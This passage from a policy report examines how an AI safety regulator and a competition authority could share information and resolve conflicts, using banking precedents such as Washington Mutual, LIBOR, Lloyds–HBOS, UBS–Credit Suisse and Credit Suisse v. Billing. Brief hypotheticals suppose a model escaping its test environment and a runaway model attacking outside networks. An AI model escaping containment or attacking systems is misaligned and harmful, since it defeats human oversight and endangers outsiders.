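*Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank*, a joint report by the inspectors general of the Treasury and the FDIC, concluded that the terms of the 2002 agreement and the OTS's reading of them "served as roadblocks". Internal emails showed that the OTS thought a deteriorating bank had to be rated 3 before the FDIC could examine it, although the agreement did not require this. In *The Role of Regulators in Exercising Their Supervision of Washington Mutual Bank*, Rymer (2010), the FDIC's inspector general, testified that the agreement seemed to "drive a wedge" between the agencies because OTS examiners took FDIC requests as an insult to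 their competence.

Better access might not have saved the bank. The FDIC's private risk grade for Washington Mutual began to fall in 2004, but its examiners still agreed with the OTS's score of 2 because borrowers were paying. The FDIC did not dispute a score until 2008. It could have taken enforcement action without the OTS, after a 60-day wait and a vote of its board, on which the OTS's director sat. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Senate Subcommittee Holds Second Hearing on Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a senior FDIC official said other agencies would have seen this as an "act of war". The two agencies did not agree on a score of 4 until 18 September 2008, a week before the OTS closed the bank.

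John Reich, who ran the OTS from 2005 to 2009, blamed Washington Mutual's failure on a $16.4 billion run on deposits that followed the collapse of Lehman Brothers. The Los Angeles Times' *WaMu failed because of run on bank, former regulatory chief says* reports his claim that the bank would have survived if the run had come two weeks later. He had a point about timing, since Congress raised the limit on insured deposits from $100,000 to $250,000 eight days after the bank closed. But JPMorgan Chase, which bought the bank for $1.9 billion, wrote its loans down by about $31 billion, and the inspectors general thought losses would eventually have used up its capital. Reich also argued that disagreement among regulators usually produces better policy, which is a reasonable view but assumes that both sides have seen the evidence.

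In July 2010 the supervisors replaced the agreement. Thompson, Murton and Glassman (2010), in *Approval of the Interagency Memorandum of Understanding on Special Examinations*, set out the changes for the FDIC's board:

| | 2002 agreement | 2010 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| When the FDIC may examine a large bank | Mainly when the bank scores 3 or worse or is short of capital | Whatever the bank's score |
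| FDIC staff on site | One examiner at each of the eight largest banks | Up to five full-time at the very largest groups, up to three at other large, complex ones |
| If the main supervisor objects | The dispute goes up to the heads of the agencies | The FDIC gives notice and goes ahead |
| The FDIC's legal power to examine | Narrowed in practice | Expressly preserved |

Under the deal, the FDIC must still use the main supervisor's reports where it can, and explain why it needs more. John Dugan, who ran the OCC, the supervisor of national banks, backed the deal as "an appropriate compromise" (OCC, 2010). That September, Corston (2010) testified for the FDIC to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the agencies had signed it. Congress voted to abolish the OTS within days of the FDIC board's approval, so nobody knows whether the new terms would have worked between the FDIC and the OTS.

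For AI, the change in the third row matters most. A safety regulator should not decide whether a competition authority's request is good enough, because the regulator may be protecting its own reputation or a lab it has grown close to.

### LIBOR

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) kept information from an agency that wanted it, whereas in the LIBOR affair officials had the information and did too little with it. LIBOR was an average, published daily, of the interest rates at which a panel of large banks said they could borrow from one another, and payments on trillions of dollars of loans and contracts depended on it. The banks' trade body, the British Bankers' Association, ran it. During the financial crisis, some banks reported rates that were too low because a high rate made a bank look weak.

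Officials heard early on that banks were under-reporting the rates used to set Libor. According to the New York Fed's *Explanatory Note*, Barclays staff remarked in a December 2007 phone call that the reported rates looked unrealistically low. On 11 April 2008 a Barclays employee told a New York Fed analyst that his bank was not posting "an honest Libor", as quoted by The Independent. That day the New York Fed told senior officials at the Federal Reserve and the Treasury that banks were under-reporting. On 1 June its president, Timothy Geithner, emailed proposals for reform to Mervyn King at the Bank of England, who passed them to the British Bankers' Association. In its account, the New York Fed does not claim to have told British officials about the Barclays employee's admission.

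The FSA, Britain's financial regulator at the time, had heard from Barclays directly. For the FSA's *Internal Audit report* (2013), its auditors searched 17 million documents and read 97,000 that mentioned LIBOR or its euro equivalent. They found 74 sets of communications that could have suggested under-reporting, 26 of them explicitly, and most of those 26 arrived between April and June 2008. They found no sign that Geithner's email reached the FSA. The FSA issued its first LIBOR fine, £59.5 million for Barclays, in June 2012.

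The FSA's excuses for missing warnings about LIBOR were partly valid. In the FSA's *Management Response* (2013), its executives accepted that it had been too narrowly focused, but pointed out that 26 explicit warnings among 97,000 documents are easy to miss while banks are collapsing. American and British regulators also began asking questions in 2008, so they spent much of the four-year delay investigating. But the FSA did not regulate contributions to LIBOR, and its staff treated the problem as the trade association's responsibility. Many of the warnings were in general market updates sent to long lists of people, none of whom was responsible for deciding what to do about them. A safety regulator would repeat this mistake if it sent a competition authority a weekly digest of everything it had heard. Each warning needs a named recipient who has to decide what to do about it and record the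 reasons.

LIBOR also shows how a cartel can hide inside a legitimate joint project. Traders at several banks were separately nudging the rate up or down to profit from their own contracts. The FSA's auditors found no sign of this in the 97,000 documents. In December 2013 the European Commission fined eight financial institutions about €1.7 billion for cartels in contracts tied to yen LIBOR and its euro equivalent.

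### How an information gateway works

Supervisors usually have a legal duty to keep firms' information secret, because firms would otherwise tell them less. An information gateway is a legal provision that lets one authority pass confidential information to another for stated uses. In Britain, an FCA official who discloses a firm's confidential information without authority commits a crime. Treasury regulations list the bodies that may receive it and the purposes allowed for each.

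A legal gateway must specify who may request or receive confidential information. It must also define what may be shared, and some laws are strict about this. In 1985 American courts held that the FTC could not show companies' merger filings even to state attorneys general. If an American competition authority found an email about a skipped safety test in a merger file, it would therefore probably need the firms' consent, or a new statute, before it could warn a safety regulator.

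The gateway's limits on how information may be used matter as much as its limits on what may be shared. The receiving authority might be free to present the information in court as evidence, or it might only be able to treat it as a lead for its own inquiries. The European Court of Justice drew this distinction in 1992, in a case about Spanish banks. Spain's authorities could not use as evidence what the banks had told the European Commission in a competition inquiry, but they did not have to suffer "acute amnesia" and could rely on it to open a national case and then gather their own proof.

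Finally, a gateway should include a rule on whether the recipient may pass the information on. Otherwise a test result that a safety regulator shares with a competition authority could end up with a third agency that has no legitimate reason to see it.

### Legal privilege

Legal privilege lets a company keep its confidential discussions with its lawyers out of court. In the United States, a company that shows a privileged memo to an outsider usually loses the privilege against everyone, and most federal appeals courts apply this rule even when the outsider is the government. The appeals court that covers California, where most of the leading AI labs are based, took this position in 2012.

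Under an exception in US federal law since 2006, a bank that gives a privileged document to its supervisor keeps the privilege against everyone else. A companion provision lets a banking agency pass the document to another federal agency without waiving the privilege. The bank can therefore show an examiner its lawyers' candid account of a mistake and still withhold it from customers who sue.

Banks can give privileged documents to their supervisors without waiving privilege against others, but no such law covers AI labs. Suppose a lab's lawyers write a memo on how a model escaped its test environment and what the lab should have done. The memo would help a safety regulator, but it would help lawyers suing the lab in a class action even more, so a cautious lab would give the regulator only a bare list of facts. The public would lose little if the bank rule were extended to AI safety regulators,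 because a court could still make the lab disclose the facts themselves. Congress adopted a similar rule outside banking in 2015, when the law that gave companies an antitrust exemption for sharing cyber threat data also provided that sending such data to the government did not waive privilege.

### The dilemma for AI

If competition enforcers receive everything that labs tell a safety regulator, the labs will tell the regulator less. Aviation offers evidence that people who report mistakes care who reads the reports. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report safety problems, but many did not trust the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. It removes names from them, and the FAA may not use them to punish the people who sent them. The scheme has since received more than two million reports.

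The aviation scheme does not protect reports of accidents or crimes. Copying the exception for crimes would be a problem in AI, because an agreement between labs to delay a feature can itself be a crime. If an engineer reported that two labs "agreed to hold off" on a feature until they had fixed it, the report could go directly to prosecutors.

If a safety regulator cannot share confidential information with competition authorities, labs could fix release dates at safety meetings and the regulator could not report it. A lab could also send the regulator an incriminating document and claim that nobody else may obtain it. The law can prevent the second problem by protecting only the regulator's copy, so that a competition authority can still demand the original from the lab in the usual way.

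California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests. It also lets state officials send the reports to other state agencies and the federal government after considering trade secrets and security, but it does not limit how recipients may use them. The state attorney general enforces both SB 53 and California's antitrust law. Rules on sharing between agencies do not govern sharing within an office that does both jobs, like the attorney general's or the FTC. Such an office would need an internal rule that keeps its safety staff's files away from its antitrust staff.

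A workable compromise is to combine the British test of reasonable suspicion with the Spanish banks rule. A competition authority could then learn of a possible cartel without every incident report becoming evidence in court. Labs would still withhold some information, since a lead can be almost as unwelcome as evidence, but an honest lab would have less to fear.

### Article 74(2) of the EU AI Act

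Article 74(2) of the EU's AI Act requires market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check AI products on the market, to report once a year to the European Commission and national competition authorities. The reports must include any information from their work that may be of "potential interest" for competition law.

The "potential interest" threshold is much lower than reasonable suspicion. A release calendar or a supplier's price list could meet it even if no one had done anything wrong. The Act's general confidentiality rules still apply, but the article does not specify whether the recipient may use the information as evidence. Annual reporting is also too slow for urgent cases, because a cartel over a product that is on the market for six months could end before the report arrives.

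The article matters less for the leading labs, though, because the Act gives the Commission, through its AI Office, exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, so national authorities do not supervise those models. The AI Office also supervises a product built on such a model when the same company makes both, as with a lab's own chatbot. A national authority is therefore more likely to report on a start-up that builds a recruitment tool on another company's model than on the few companies where collusion would do the most damage.

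The AI Act imposes no matching duty on the AI Office to report what it learns about general-purpose models. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which also enforces competition law, so a lab cannot easily tell how widely its safety documents will be shared. Meanwhile, nobody has to tell national competition authorities anything about the largest developers. A published protocol between the two parts of the Commission would help both labs and national authorities. It could adopt the reasonable-suspicion test, set a reporting deadline in days and specify when national authorities are told about a case.

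### Examiners who stay at the firm

Bank supervisors keep staff at the largest banks all year, and continuous supervision would suit frontier AI in some ways. Labs change their models between releases and use them internally before the public sees them, so an inspection on release day would miss a good deal. Because there are so few leading developers, a regulator could keep a small team at each.

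Washington Mutual's failure shows the limits of on-site supervision. The OTS raised its examination time there from 17,285 hours in 2003 to more than 31,000 in 2007, the equivalent of over 15 full-time staff. Its examiners found the weaknesses that later brought down the bank, but their managers accepted the bank's promises to fix them. The FSA's executives doubted that even a constant presence would catch hidden collusion. They thought that spotting the LIBOR traders in real time might have required supervisors in many dealing rooms at once, and that regulators have to rely partly on firms' own controls, whistleblowers and heavy fines.

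Resident examiners would also see far more commercial information than a regulator that tests models by appointment. Just by being on site, they would learn about release schedules and about hiring and computing budgets. The same goes for outside evaluators who work inside labs. A safety regulator with more of this information has more to filter out before it shares anything through its gateway.

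A competition authority needs a dependable way to request particular records from a safety regulator that is obliged to answer. It does not need its own examiners on site. The FDIC did, because it had to judge the same loans as the OTS, but a competition authority rarely needs to know how a model behaves. Permanent access to every lab's plans would alarm the labs for little gain.

### Five records

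The rules below cover five records that a lab might give a safety regulator that has legal powers and is separate from the competition authority. Except in the first row, they assume that the competition authority may use what it receives only as a lead.

| Record | What other safety authorities see | What the competition authority sees | Permitted competition use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability test result | The full result, if they can keep it secure | A short summary, on request | Checking a lab's claim that a danger justified joint action |
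| Incident report | The technical part | Only a passage that suggests an unlawful agreement | Opening an inquiry |
| Planned release date | Those due to test the model see the date | The date and any changes, on suspicion or on request in an open case | Opening or pursuing an inquiry |
| Computing plans | Rough size and timing of large training runs | Nothing routinely; details on suspicion or on request in an open case | Opening or pursuing an inquiry |
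| Prices | Nothing | Unpublished prices that rivals have discussed, straight away | Opening an inquiry |

A dangerous-capability test might show that a model can plan a serious cyberattack. Other safety authorities need the details, because the same weakness may exist in models they oversee. The competition authority needs information about the test only when labs cite the danger to justify a joint project. The safety regulator can then confirm that the danger was real and say how serious it was, without sharing instructions for the attack.

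The safety regulator should ask labs to report each incident in two documents. The technical one would cover what the model did, how the lab noticed and what fixed it. The commercial one would cover affected customers and any delay to a release, and would stay with the regulator. This split would make it easier to warn other labs, and engineers would not have to guess which sentences might raise antitrust concerns. If the report shows that people lost money or data, a consumer protection authority should also receive the part that concerns those people.

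Release dates are the hardest of the five. The safety regulator needs them to schedule its tests, but rivals could use them to coordinate. Suppose three labs meet to discuss a flaw in all their models, and within a week all three postpone a release. The delays would look like the work of a cartel, but each lab may have decided alone that it could not ship a faulty product. If the safety regulator passes the dates to the competition authority, it should also explain that the labs had just learned of the flaw. The competition authority can then ask the labs whether they decided separately, which would be lawful.

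Computing plans need similar care because a competitor who knows when a large training run will start can estimate when the next model will appear. A safety regulator can usually do its job with approximate information, such as that a run will be several times larger than the lab's last one and start in the spring. If a competition authority is reviewing a merger or a deal between a lab and a cloud company, it can use its own powers to get the exact figures from the firms.

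A safety regulator has little reason to collect prices, but it may receive them by accident, for example in a customer contract attached to an incident report. It should delete them and tell the lab to leave them out next time. But if a document shows rivals discussing what they will charge, the regulator should keep it and tell the competition authority the same day, because rivals have no safety reason to discuss prices.

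## Deciding who prevails when safety and competition conflict

A safety regulator and a competition authority can have the same information and still want opposite outcomes. Suppose a lab runs out of money while holding the weights of a dangerous model (the numbers that make up the trained system), and the only buyer able to secure them this week is its largest rival. The safety regulator would want the sale to go through, while the competition authority would want to block it. A memorandum of understanding will not settle that conflict, so legislators have to decide in advance which authority prevails.

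Financial supervision offers four ways to settle these conflicts. Both authorities can present their views to a judge, who then decides. A minister or the safety authority can override competition concerns. The safety authority can hold a narrow veto over the competition authority. Judges can also rule that competition law does not apply where regulation is already close.

### Bank mergers: two authorities and a judge

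In the early 1960s the second and third largest of Philadelphia's 42 commercial banks agreed to merge. The Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, had to ask the Attorney General, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC how the merger would affect competition. All three advised that it would substantially reduce competition, but the Comptroller approved it. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the US Supreme Court blocked the merger because the new bank would have held at least 30 per cent of the local market. The Court held that the Comptroller's approval did not protect the merger from antitrust law, and it rejected the argument that Philadelphia needed a bigger bank to attract business.

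Congress replied with the Bank Merger Act, enacted as *Public Law 89-356* (1966). It forgave almost every merger completed before 17 June 1963, the day of the Philadelphia ruling, and set up a procedure for later ones:

1. The bank regulator asks the Attorney General and the other bank regulators for reports on competition. They have 30 days, or 10 in an emergency.
2. The regulator may not approve a monopoly. It may approve a merger that would substantially reduce competition only if the merger's benefit to "the convenience and needs of the community to be served" clearly outweighs the harm.
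3. After approval, the banks wait 30 days, or five in an emergency.
4. An antitrust suit filed in that time freezes the merger automatically, unless the court orders otherwise.
5. The court decides the case afresh, using the same test as the regulator, which may appear in court to defend its decision.
6. If nobody sues in time, nobody can later attack the merger itself except as monopolisation.

When a bank is about to fail, its regulator can skip the reports and the banks can merge the same day.

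The Supreme Court clarified the details in *United States v. First City National Bank of Houston* (1967), after the Comptroller had approved two more mergers despite adverse reports. It ruled that the banks must prove the benefits. The judge may find the Comptroller's reasons persuasive but does not have to defer to them. It also said the freeze should normally last until the appeals end, because merged banks are hard to separate again. The president of the bankers' association had told Congress that unmerging them was "nightmarish even in the abstract". In a Nashville case a year later, the Court added that banks relying on a public benefit must show that they had tried to achieve it without merging with a competitor, or that trying would have been pointless.

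The bank merger history matters for joint safety work because the engineers' society lost its 1978 case when the Court refused to weigh safety against competition. The Bank Merger Act shows that Congress can tell judges to weigh a public benefit, and in the Houston case the Court saw no great difficulty in doing so. It stressed, however, that the effect on competition remained the standard and that judges were not becoming planners. The benefit was also familiar, since "the community to be served" mostly means people who might use the bank. If a runaway model breaks into someone's network, that person is not part of any lab's community in that sense. A statute for AI would therefore have to tell judges to weigh harm to outsiders.

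The procedure also depends on both authorities being willing to disagree with each other. In September 2024 the Comptroller's office and the FDIC tightened their merger policies, and the Justice Department withdrew its 1995 guidelines on bank mergers. The two bank regulators undid their changes in May 2025, under a new president, and Congress cancelled the Comptroller's 2024 rule the next month.

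Capital One's $35 billion purchase of Discover, which created the largest American credit-card lender by balances, shows how the procedure works when nobody challenges a merger in court. The companies announced the deal in February 2024. The Federal Reserve and the Comptroller approved it on 18 April 2025, the Justice Department did not sue, and the deal closed 30 days later, on 18 May. Fifth Third's $10.9 billion purchase of Comerica, announced in October 2025, closed in only about four months. The newer deals may have moved faster because they raised fewer problems or because officials scrutinized them less. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, because the Justice Department usually settles its objections in private by getting the banks to sell branches.

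An automatic freeze during a lawsuit makes sense for a merger, which is hard to undo, but it makes less sense for a joint testing programme, which labs can stop quickly. Freezing the programme could leave a danger in place until the case ends. FindLaw's *Antitrust Analysis of Bank Mergers* states that only the federal government is entitled to the freeze, but a private suit triggered one in *First Midland Bank & Trust Co. v. Chem. Finan. Corp* (1977), in a federal court in Michigan. If private plaintiffs could freeze AI safety projects, a rival left out of a project could stop it by suing.

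### Lloyds and HBOS: a minister overrides

In 2001 the British government stopped Lloyds TSB from buying the bank Abbey National. Finextra's *Hewitt vetoes Lloyds/TSB Abbey merger* reports that the minister blocked the deal because customers would face higher prices and less innovation. Seven years later Lloyds TSB wanted to buy HBOS, Britain's biggest mortgage lender, and this time the government supported the deal.

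The banks announced the merger on 18 September 2008, three days after Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. At the time, British merger law did not let ministers overrule competition concerns on grounds of financial stability, but it did let a minister add a new ground during a case if Parliament approved. The business secretary, John Hutton, used that power on the day of the announcement and gave the Office of Fair Trading (OFT), then the competition authority, until 24 October to report. Parliament approved the new ground on 22 October, and it took effect on the day the report was due.

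The Office of Fair Trading's *Anticipated acquisition by Lloyds TSB plc of HBOS plc* (2008) warned of harm in three markets. In current accounts, HBOS had been a major driver of competition until a few weeks earlier. The OFT expected the merged bank to have so many customers that it would gain more by charging them extra than by winning new ones. It had the same worry about small-business banking in Scotland, and a weaker one about mortgages. According to BusinessCar, the merged bank would have about 25 per cent of personal accounts and 28 per cent of the mortgage market. Lloyds offered no remedies, and the OFT wanted the Competition Commission to hold a full inquiry, though it admitted that the commission might disagree with it after 24 weeks of work.

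By then Peter Mandelson had replaced Hutton. The law bound him to accept the OFT's findings on competition, but he could decide how much weight to give them. He cleared the merger on 31 October because he thought the benefit to financial stability outweighed the harm. This division of authority is a good feature of the British system because it made the minister say openly that he was accepting a loss of competition.

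Six Scottish residents then challenged the decision, arguing among other things that the government's bank rescue package, announced on 13 October, had given HBOS another way to survive. On 10 December, 12 days after the group filed the challenge, the Competition Appeal Tribunal rejected it as having no legal merit (*Merger Action Group v Secretary of State for Business*, 2008). The tribunal could only review whether the decision was lawful, and the group accepted that the tribunal would not rule on whether the merger was a good idea.

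The residents still had a point, because the government had partly created the need it relied on to justify the merger. It had offered £37 billion to three banks, including Lloyds and HBOS, but those two would get their share only if they merged. The OFT thought that without the merger HBOS would probably have carried on with public support, and that the government could later have sold it to a bank with no overlapping business or let it become independent again.

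HBOS's losses were so large that the state ended up owning about 43 per cent of the merged bank. As a condition of approving this state aid, the European Commission made Lloyds sell more than 600 branches, which became a separate bank, TSB, in 2013. TSB was supposed to restore some competition, but in July 2025 its Spanish owner agreed to sell it to Santander, another of Britain's largest banks. In 2016 the CMA investigated retail banking and found that the older and larger banks did not have to work hard enough for their customers. That fits the OFT's warning, but British customers had rarely switched banks before the merger either, so nobody can say how much of the problem the merger caused.

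### UBS and Credit Suisse: the supervisor overrides

Swiss law lets the banking supervisor, FINMA, take over the review of a bank merger from the Competition Commission if FINMA considers the merger necessary to protect creditors. The Commission then only gives an opinion. On Sunday 19 March 2023, after a run on Credit Suisse, UBS agreed to buy the bank, its largest domestic rival, for 3 billion Swiss francs. FINMA let the deal go ahead at once, and the government used emergency powers so that neither bank's shareholders had to vote.

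The Competition Commission gave its opinion in September, three months after the takeover had closed. It found that UBS had become much stronger in several markets, particularly lending to companies, and recommended a closer examination. FINMA ended its review in June 2024 without that examination and imposed no conditions. It concluded that the merger would not eliminate effective competition in any market. That test is easier for a merger to pass than the one the OFT had applied to HBOS.

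Since UBS took over Credit Suisse, Swiss companies have complained of more expensive loans and stricter terms, especially those that used to borrow from both banks. The complaints do not prove that UBS used its new power, because other banks have taken some of the business and interest rates and capital rules were changing at the same time. But FINMA had little reason to look hard for harm that it had itself caused. The courts were also slow to check other parts of the rescue. FINMA wiped out about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse bonds on the weekend of the takeover, and a Swiss court did not rule this unlawful until October 2025. FINMA appealed the ruling.

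Both overrides probably helped to stop a panic, as intended, but they allowed permanent mergers in response to emergencies that lasted weeks or months. In AI, an override could often be temporary. For example, a minister could let two labs share engineers and computing power for 60 days to contain a model that is attacking outside systems, after which the permission would lapse.

Britain could already use its merger override for AI. If labs proposed to merge, a minister could add AI safety to the public-interest grounds for intervening, as Hutton did with financial stability and ministers did in 2020 with the ability to fight public health emergencies. The override covers only mergers, so it would not protect an agreement between labs that stay separate. In the United States, official approval would not be enough to protect either a merger or an agreement, as the oil companies found in 1940.

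### Britain's prudential veto

A veto is a smaller intervention, because the safety authority only stops its counterpart from doing one particular thing. Since 2013 Britain's prudential regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), has been able to order its conduct counterpart, the FCA, not to act. *The Regulators*, a part of Britain's main financial services statute, sets three conditions:

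- The FCA is proposing to use its regulatory or insolvency powers on a firm or group of firms that the PRA supervises.
- The PRA believes that this may threaten the stability of the financial system, cause a firm to fail in a way that harms the system, or interrupt core services such as payments and deposits.
- The PRA believes that the order is necessary to avoid that result.

For example, the FCA might plan to make a weak bank compensate all its customers at once, and the PRA might fear that this would bankrupt it. The PRA could then forbid the payments or allow them only over several years. Legally, the PRA needs only to be of the opinion that the FCA's plan "may" make the bank fail, and does not have to prove that it would. The FCA can disregard the order if obeying it would breach Britain's international obligations.

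The PRA's veto does not cover the FCA's powers under competition law. The FCA can still investigate whole markets, a power it shares with the CMA under *Consumer protection and competition* (2023), and pursue cartels under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* (2000). The PRA can therefore stop a fine for mis-selling but not one for price fixing. This limit is sensible because a supervisor worried about its banks' profits could easily find reasons to treat a cartel leniently.

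No use of the veto is publicly known. The Prudential Regulation Authority (2026) describes regular coordination with the FCA in its latest annual report and mentions no such order, though this is little evidence about earlier years. The threat of a veto may be enough to settle disputes, or the two regulators may rarely have serious ones. An earlier version of their memorandum referred serious policy conflicts to their chief executives and then to their boards. The FCA's chief executive also sits on the committee that runs the PRA. If the FCA drops a plan because it expects a veto, there may be no public record of it. A similar veto for AI should therefore require the safety regulator to publish any formal objection, even if the competition authority gives way first.

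The design has spread within British regulation. Better Regulation's *Power of FCA to require Regulator to refrain from specified action* reproduces a law that lets the FCA block actions by the Payment Systems Regulator in much the same way. An authority can therefore hold a veto in one area and be subject to one in another.

In AI, a safety regulator would most likely use a veto against a competition remedy. A competition authority that finds a lab has abused a dominant position might order it to give rivals access to its best model or to share technical details. If the model can plan serious cyberattacks, that order would spread the danger. The safety regulator could block that part of the remedy and leave any fine and the rest of the case alone.

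### *Credit Suisse v. Billing*: courts displace antitrust

Judges may have to decide who prevails if legislators have not. In January 2002, 60 investors sued ten investment banks, including an American arm of Credit Suisse, over the sale of shares in several hundred technology companies. Banks form groups called syndicates to sell a company's first shares to the public. The investors alleged that the banks had agreed to sell the most popular shares only to buyers who promised to buy more later at higher prices, buy less attractive shares too, or pay very high commissions.

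The federal government argued on both sides. The SEC wanted the courts to bar the suit entirely, and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division wanted it to go ahead. The government's lawyers then proposed a compromise in the Supreme Court, asking it to let the trial judge find out whether the banned conduct could be separated from the permitted kind. The Court rejected the compromise in 2007 and threw out the suit, with only Justice Clarence Thomas dissenting. Its opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, relies on four factors:

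1. A regulator has the legal power to supervise the conduct.
2. It actually uses that power.
3. Applying both sets of law could produce conflicting guidance or requirements.
4. The conduct lies at the heart of the market that the regulator oversees.

The third factor, whether the two laws conflicted, was the difficult one. The investors argued that they did not, because the SEC had also banned the practices. Justice Stephen Breyer answered for the majority that the line between banned and permitted conduct was very fine. A bank could lawfully ask an investor how many shares it hoped to own in six months, but not how many it would buy as soon as trading began. The same conversation could be evidence of lawful or unlawful conduct. Different juries would reach different conclusions, and banks would avoid lawful cooperation for fear of triple damages. The SEC had warned of a "chilling effect"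 on joint work that the economy needed.

AI labs make almost the same argument about joint safety work. The Court accepted it for banks partly because it thought an antitrust suit was hardly needed. The SEC was already enforcing its rules, investors could claim damages under securities law, and the SEC had a legal duty to consider competition. Thomas thought none of this should have mattered, because the securities statutes expressly preserve other legal remedies.

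Later courts have looked closely at how active the regulator was. In 2009 the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit applied the four factors and dismissed a claim that brokers had fixed the fees for borrowing shares. But a federal judge in Massachusetts let a case go ahead against private equity firms accused of agreeing not to outbid one another for companies, because the SEC did not supervise that conduct closely. The firms later settled for about $590 million.

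Frontier AI in the United States would fail most of the test today:

| Factor | Banks selling new shares | AI labs in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Power to supervise | The SEC can permit or forbid almost every step | No federal safety regulator has statutory power over labs |
| Active use | Detailed rules and enforcement cases | Model tests by consent; FTC subpoenas on security and consumer protection |
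| Risk of conflict | SEC rules encourage some joint conduct and ban similar conduct | The White House Accord encourages meetings but creates no legal duties |
| Heart of the regulated market | Yes | Perhaps, once there is a regulated market |

*Billing* is therefore unlikely to stop the plaintiffs now suing four labs over an alleged slowdown. The labs' position looks more like that of the New York Stock Exchange in 1963, after it had made its members cut off a securities dealer's phone lines. The Supreme Court let the dealer bring an antitrust suit because the SEC had no power to review what the exchange had done. The state laws in California and New York would not help the labs much either. A state can shield conduct from federal antitrust law only if it clearly intends to replace competition and actively supervises the result, which a disclosure law does not do.

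If Congress creates a safety regulator, it might unintentionally weaken antitrust law. After a few years of active supervision, a judge might rule that antitrust law no longer covers the labs' safety meetings. Under *Billing*, that protection can extend even to conduct the regulator forbids, so the victims of a cartel would have to rely on the regulator to punish it. Congress can settle the question in advance by stating in the statute whether antitrust law still applies, as it did for telecoms in 1996. The statute should mention antitrust law by name, because the Court did not find the general wording in the securities laws enough to preserve antitrust claims.

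### ANZ: two authorities, one share sale

Australia had no such rule when its authorities disagreed over a similar case. In August 2015 ANZ, one of the country's four largest banks, raised A$2.5 billion by selling new shares to large investors. Three investment banks, Citigroup, Deutsche Bank and JPMorgan, had promised to buy any unsold shares, and ended up with about 25 million, nearly a third of the offer. Selling them all at once could have pushed the price down.

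The ACCC, the competition authority, concluded that the banks had agreed to limit their sales. JPMorgan received immunity for cooperating. In June 2018 prosecutors brought criminal cartel charges against ANZ, Citigroup, Deutsche Bank and six executives, who faced up to ten years in prison. Bankers replied that the firms underwriting a share sale routinely discuss how to handle unsold shares in an orderly way, and that no regulator had told them doing so was a crime. The case stalled over disputes about the wording of the charges and how investigators had gathered JPMorgan's evidence. Prosecutors dropped the last charges in February 2022, before any trial.

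ASIC, the securities regulator, sued ANZ over the same deal, but for failing to tell the stock market that the underwriters had taken so many shares. The court agreed in 2023 and fined the bank A$900,000.

The two cases were compatible in law, because a bank can both join a cartel and mislead the market. But the cartel case lasted almost four years and ended without a ruling on whether underwriters may discuss unsold shares, which the industry most needed to know. Under *Billing*, an American court would probably have dismissed the cartel charges at the start. That would have been quicker, but the Australian approach at least left room for a court to find a cartel that the securities regulator had not looked for. The ACCC and ASIC would have done better to publish joint guidance on unsold shares before anyone faced prison. Labs that discuss a flaw common to their models are in much the same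 position as the underwriters, because they cannot sensibly fix it without discussing what each will do next.

### Which rule suits which AI conflict

| Rule | Speed | Accountability | Main risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared decision, with a court behind it | A few months if nobody sues, often years if someone does | High: written reports, and a judge who decides afresh | Authorities under one president may stop disagreeing; rivals may sue to cause delay |
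| Override by a minister or safety authority | Hours to weeks | Low: courts check legality, often too late to matter | A government can help create the emergency that it cites |
| Limited veto | Days | Moderate if published, low if not | A regulator may protect firms that it has grown close to |
| Courts displace antitrust | Years; *Billing* took more than five | Low once antitrust is gone, because victims depend on the regulator | A regulator may stop enforcing after the protection is in place |

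Lasting arrangements should go through the shared procedure. When rival labs want to own a testing company together, or to merge because one of them can no longer afford to guard its models, there is usually time for two written opinions and a judge's ruling. The labs should have to show, as the Nashville banks had to, that they could not get the same safety benefit with less harm to competition. While the case runs, a merger should stay on hold, but a testing programme should continue unless the court stops it.

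An accident in progress justifies overriding competition rules, because a lab may need a rival's help within hours. The override should expire automatically, and the competition authority should publish its opinion within days. Minutes of what the labs told each other would let the authority check afterwards whether they had discussed only the emergency. If selling a failing lab is proposed as the only way to secure its model, the override should cover custody of the model and leave the sale to the ordinary procedure. Britain and Switzerland had no such option in their bank rescues, because a bank's deposits cannot be held in custody for six months while a sale is reviewed.

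A safety regulator's veto fits best where a competition remedy would cause danger, such as an order to share a hazardous model. As in Britain, it should not cover cartel investigations. The safety regulator should have to name the danger and set an end date for the veto, and the competition authority should be able to ask a court to review the decision.

Court-made displacement is the worst of the four rules for AI at present. Its outcome would depend on which case reached a judge first. Because there is no federal safety regulator, a ruling in the labs' favour would also leave nobody overseeing conduct that antitrust law no longer covered.

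## Clearing joint safety projects in advance

The underwriters in the ANZ case learned of the ACCC's objection only after they had carried out their arrangement. Labs can avoid this by asking a competition authority about a joint safety project before they start. However, most of the procedures for doing so are slow, and most leave others free to sue.

### Six routes

| Route | Who starts it | What they disclose | Time | Whom it binds |
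|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department business review letter | Companies with a plan | All relevant data and documents | Usually three to six months | Nobody; it states the department's present intentions |
| FTC advisory opinion | Companies with a plan | A full account of the plan | Often months | The FTC, until it withdraws the opinion |
| Notification under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Members of a research venture or standards body | Members' names and the venture's aims | Filing within 90 days of signing | Courts, which may award only actual damages |
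| Defense Production Act voluntary agreement | A government department | The agreement's text and records of meetings | About three months in 2020 | Courts, in federal and state antitrust cases |
| EU informal guidance | Companies with a novel question | The plan and their own legal assessment | No deadline | Nobody, but the Commission would not normally fine those who follow it |
| UK informal guidance | Companies planning an environmental agreement | The plan and their own legal assessment | No deadline | The CMA, in practice |

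Companies can request a business review letter by describing a planned activity to the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. The Division can reply that it has no present intention to sue, warn that it might, or decline to answer. Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?* (2026) counts more than 150 letters from 1991 to 2021. The programme was then inactive until 8 July 2026, when Dina Kallay, a senior official in the Division, invited new requests.

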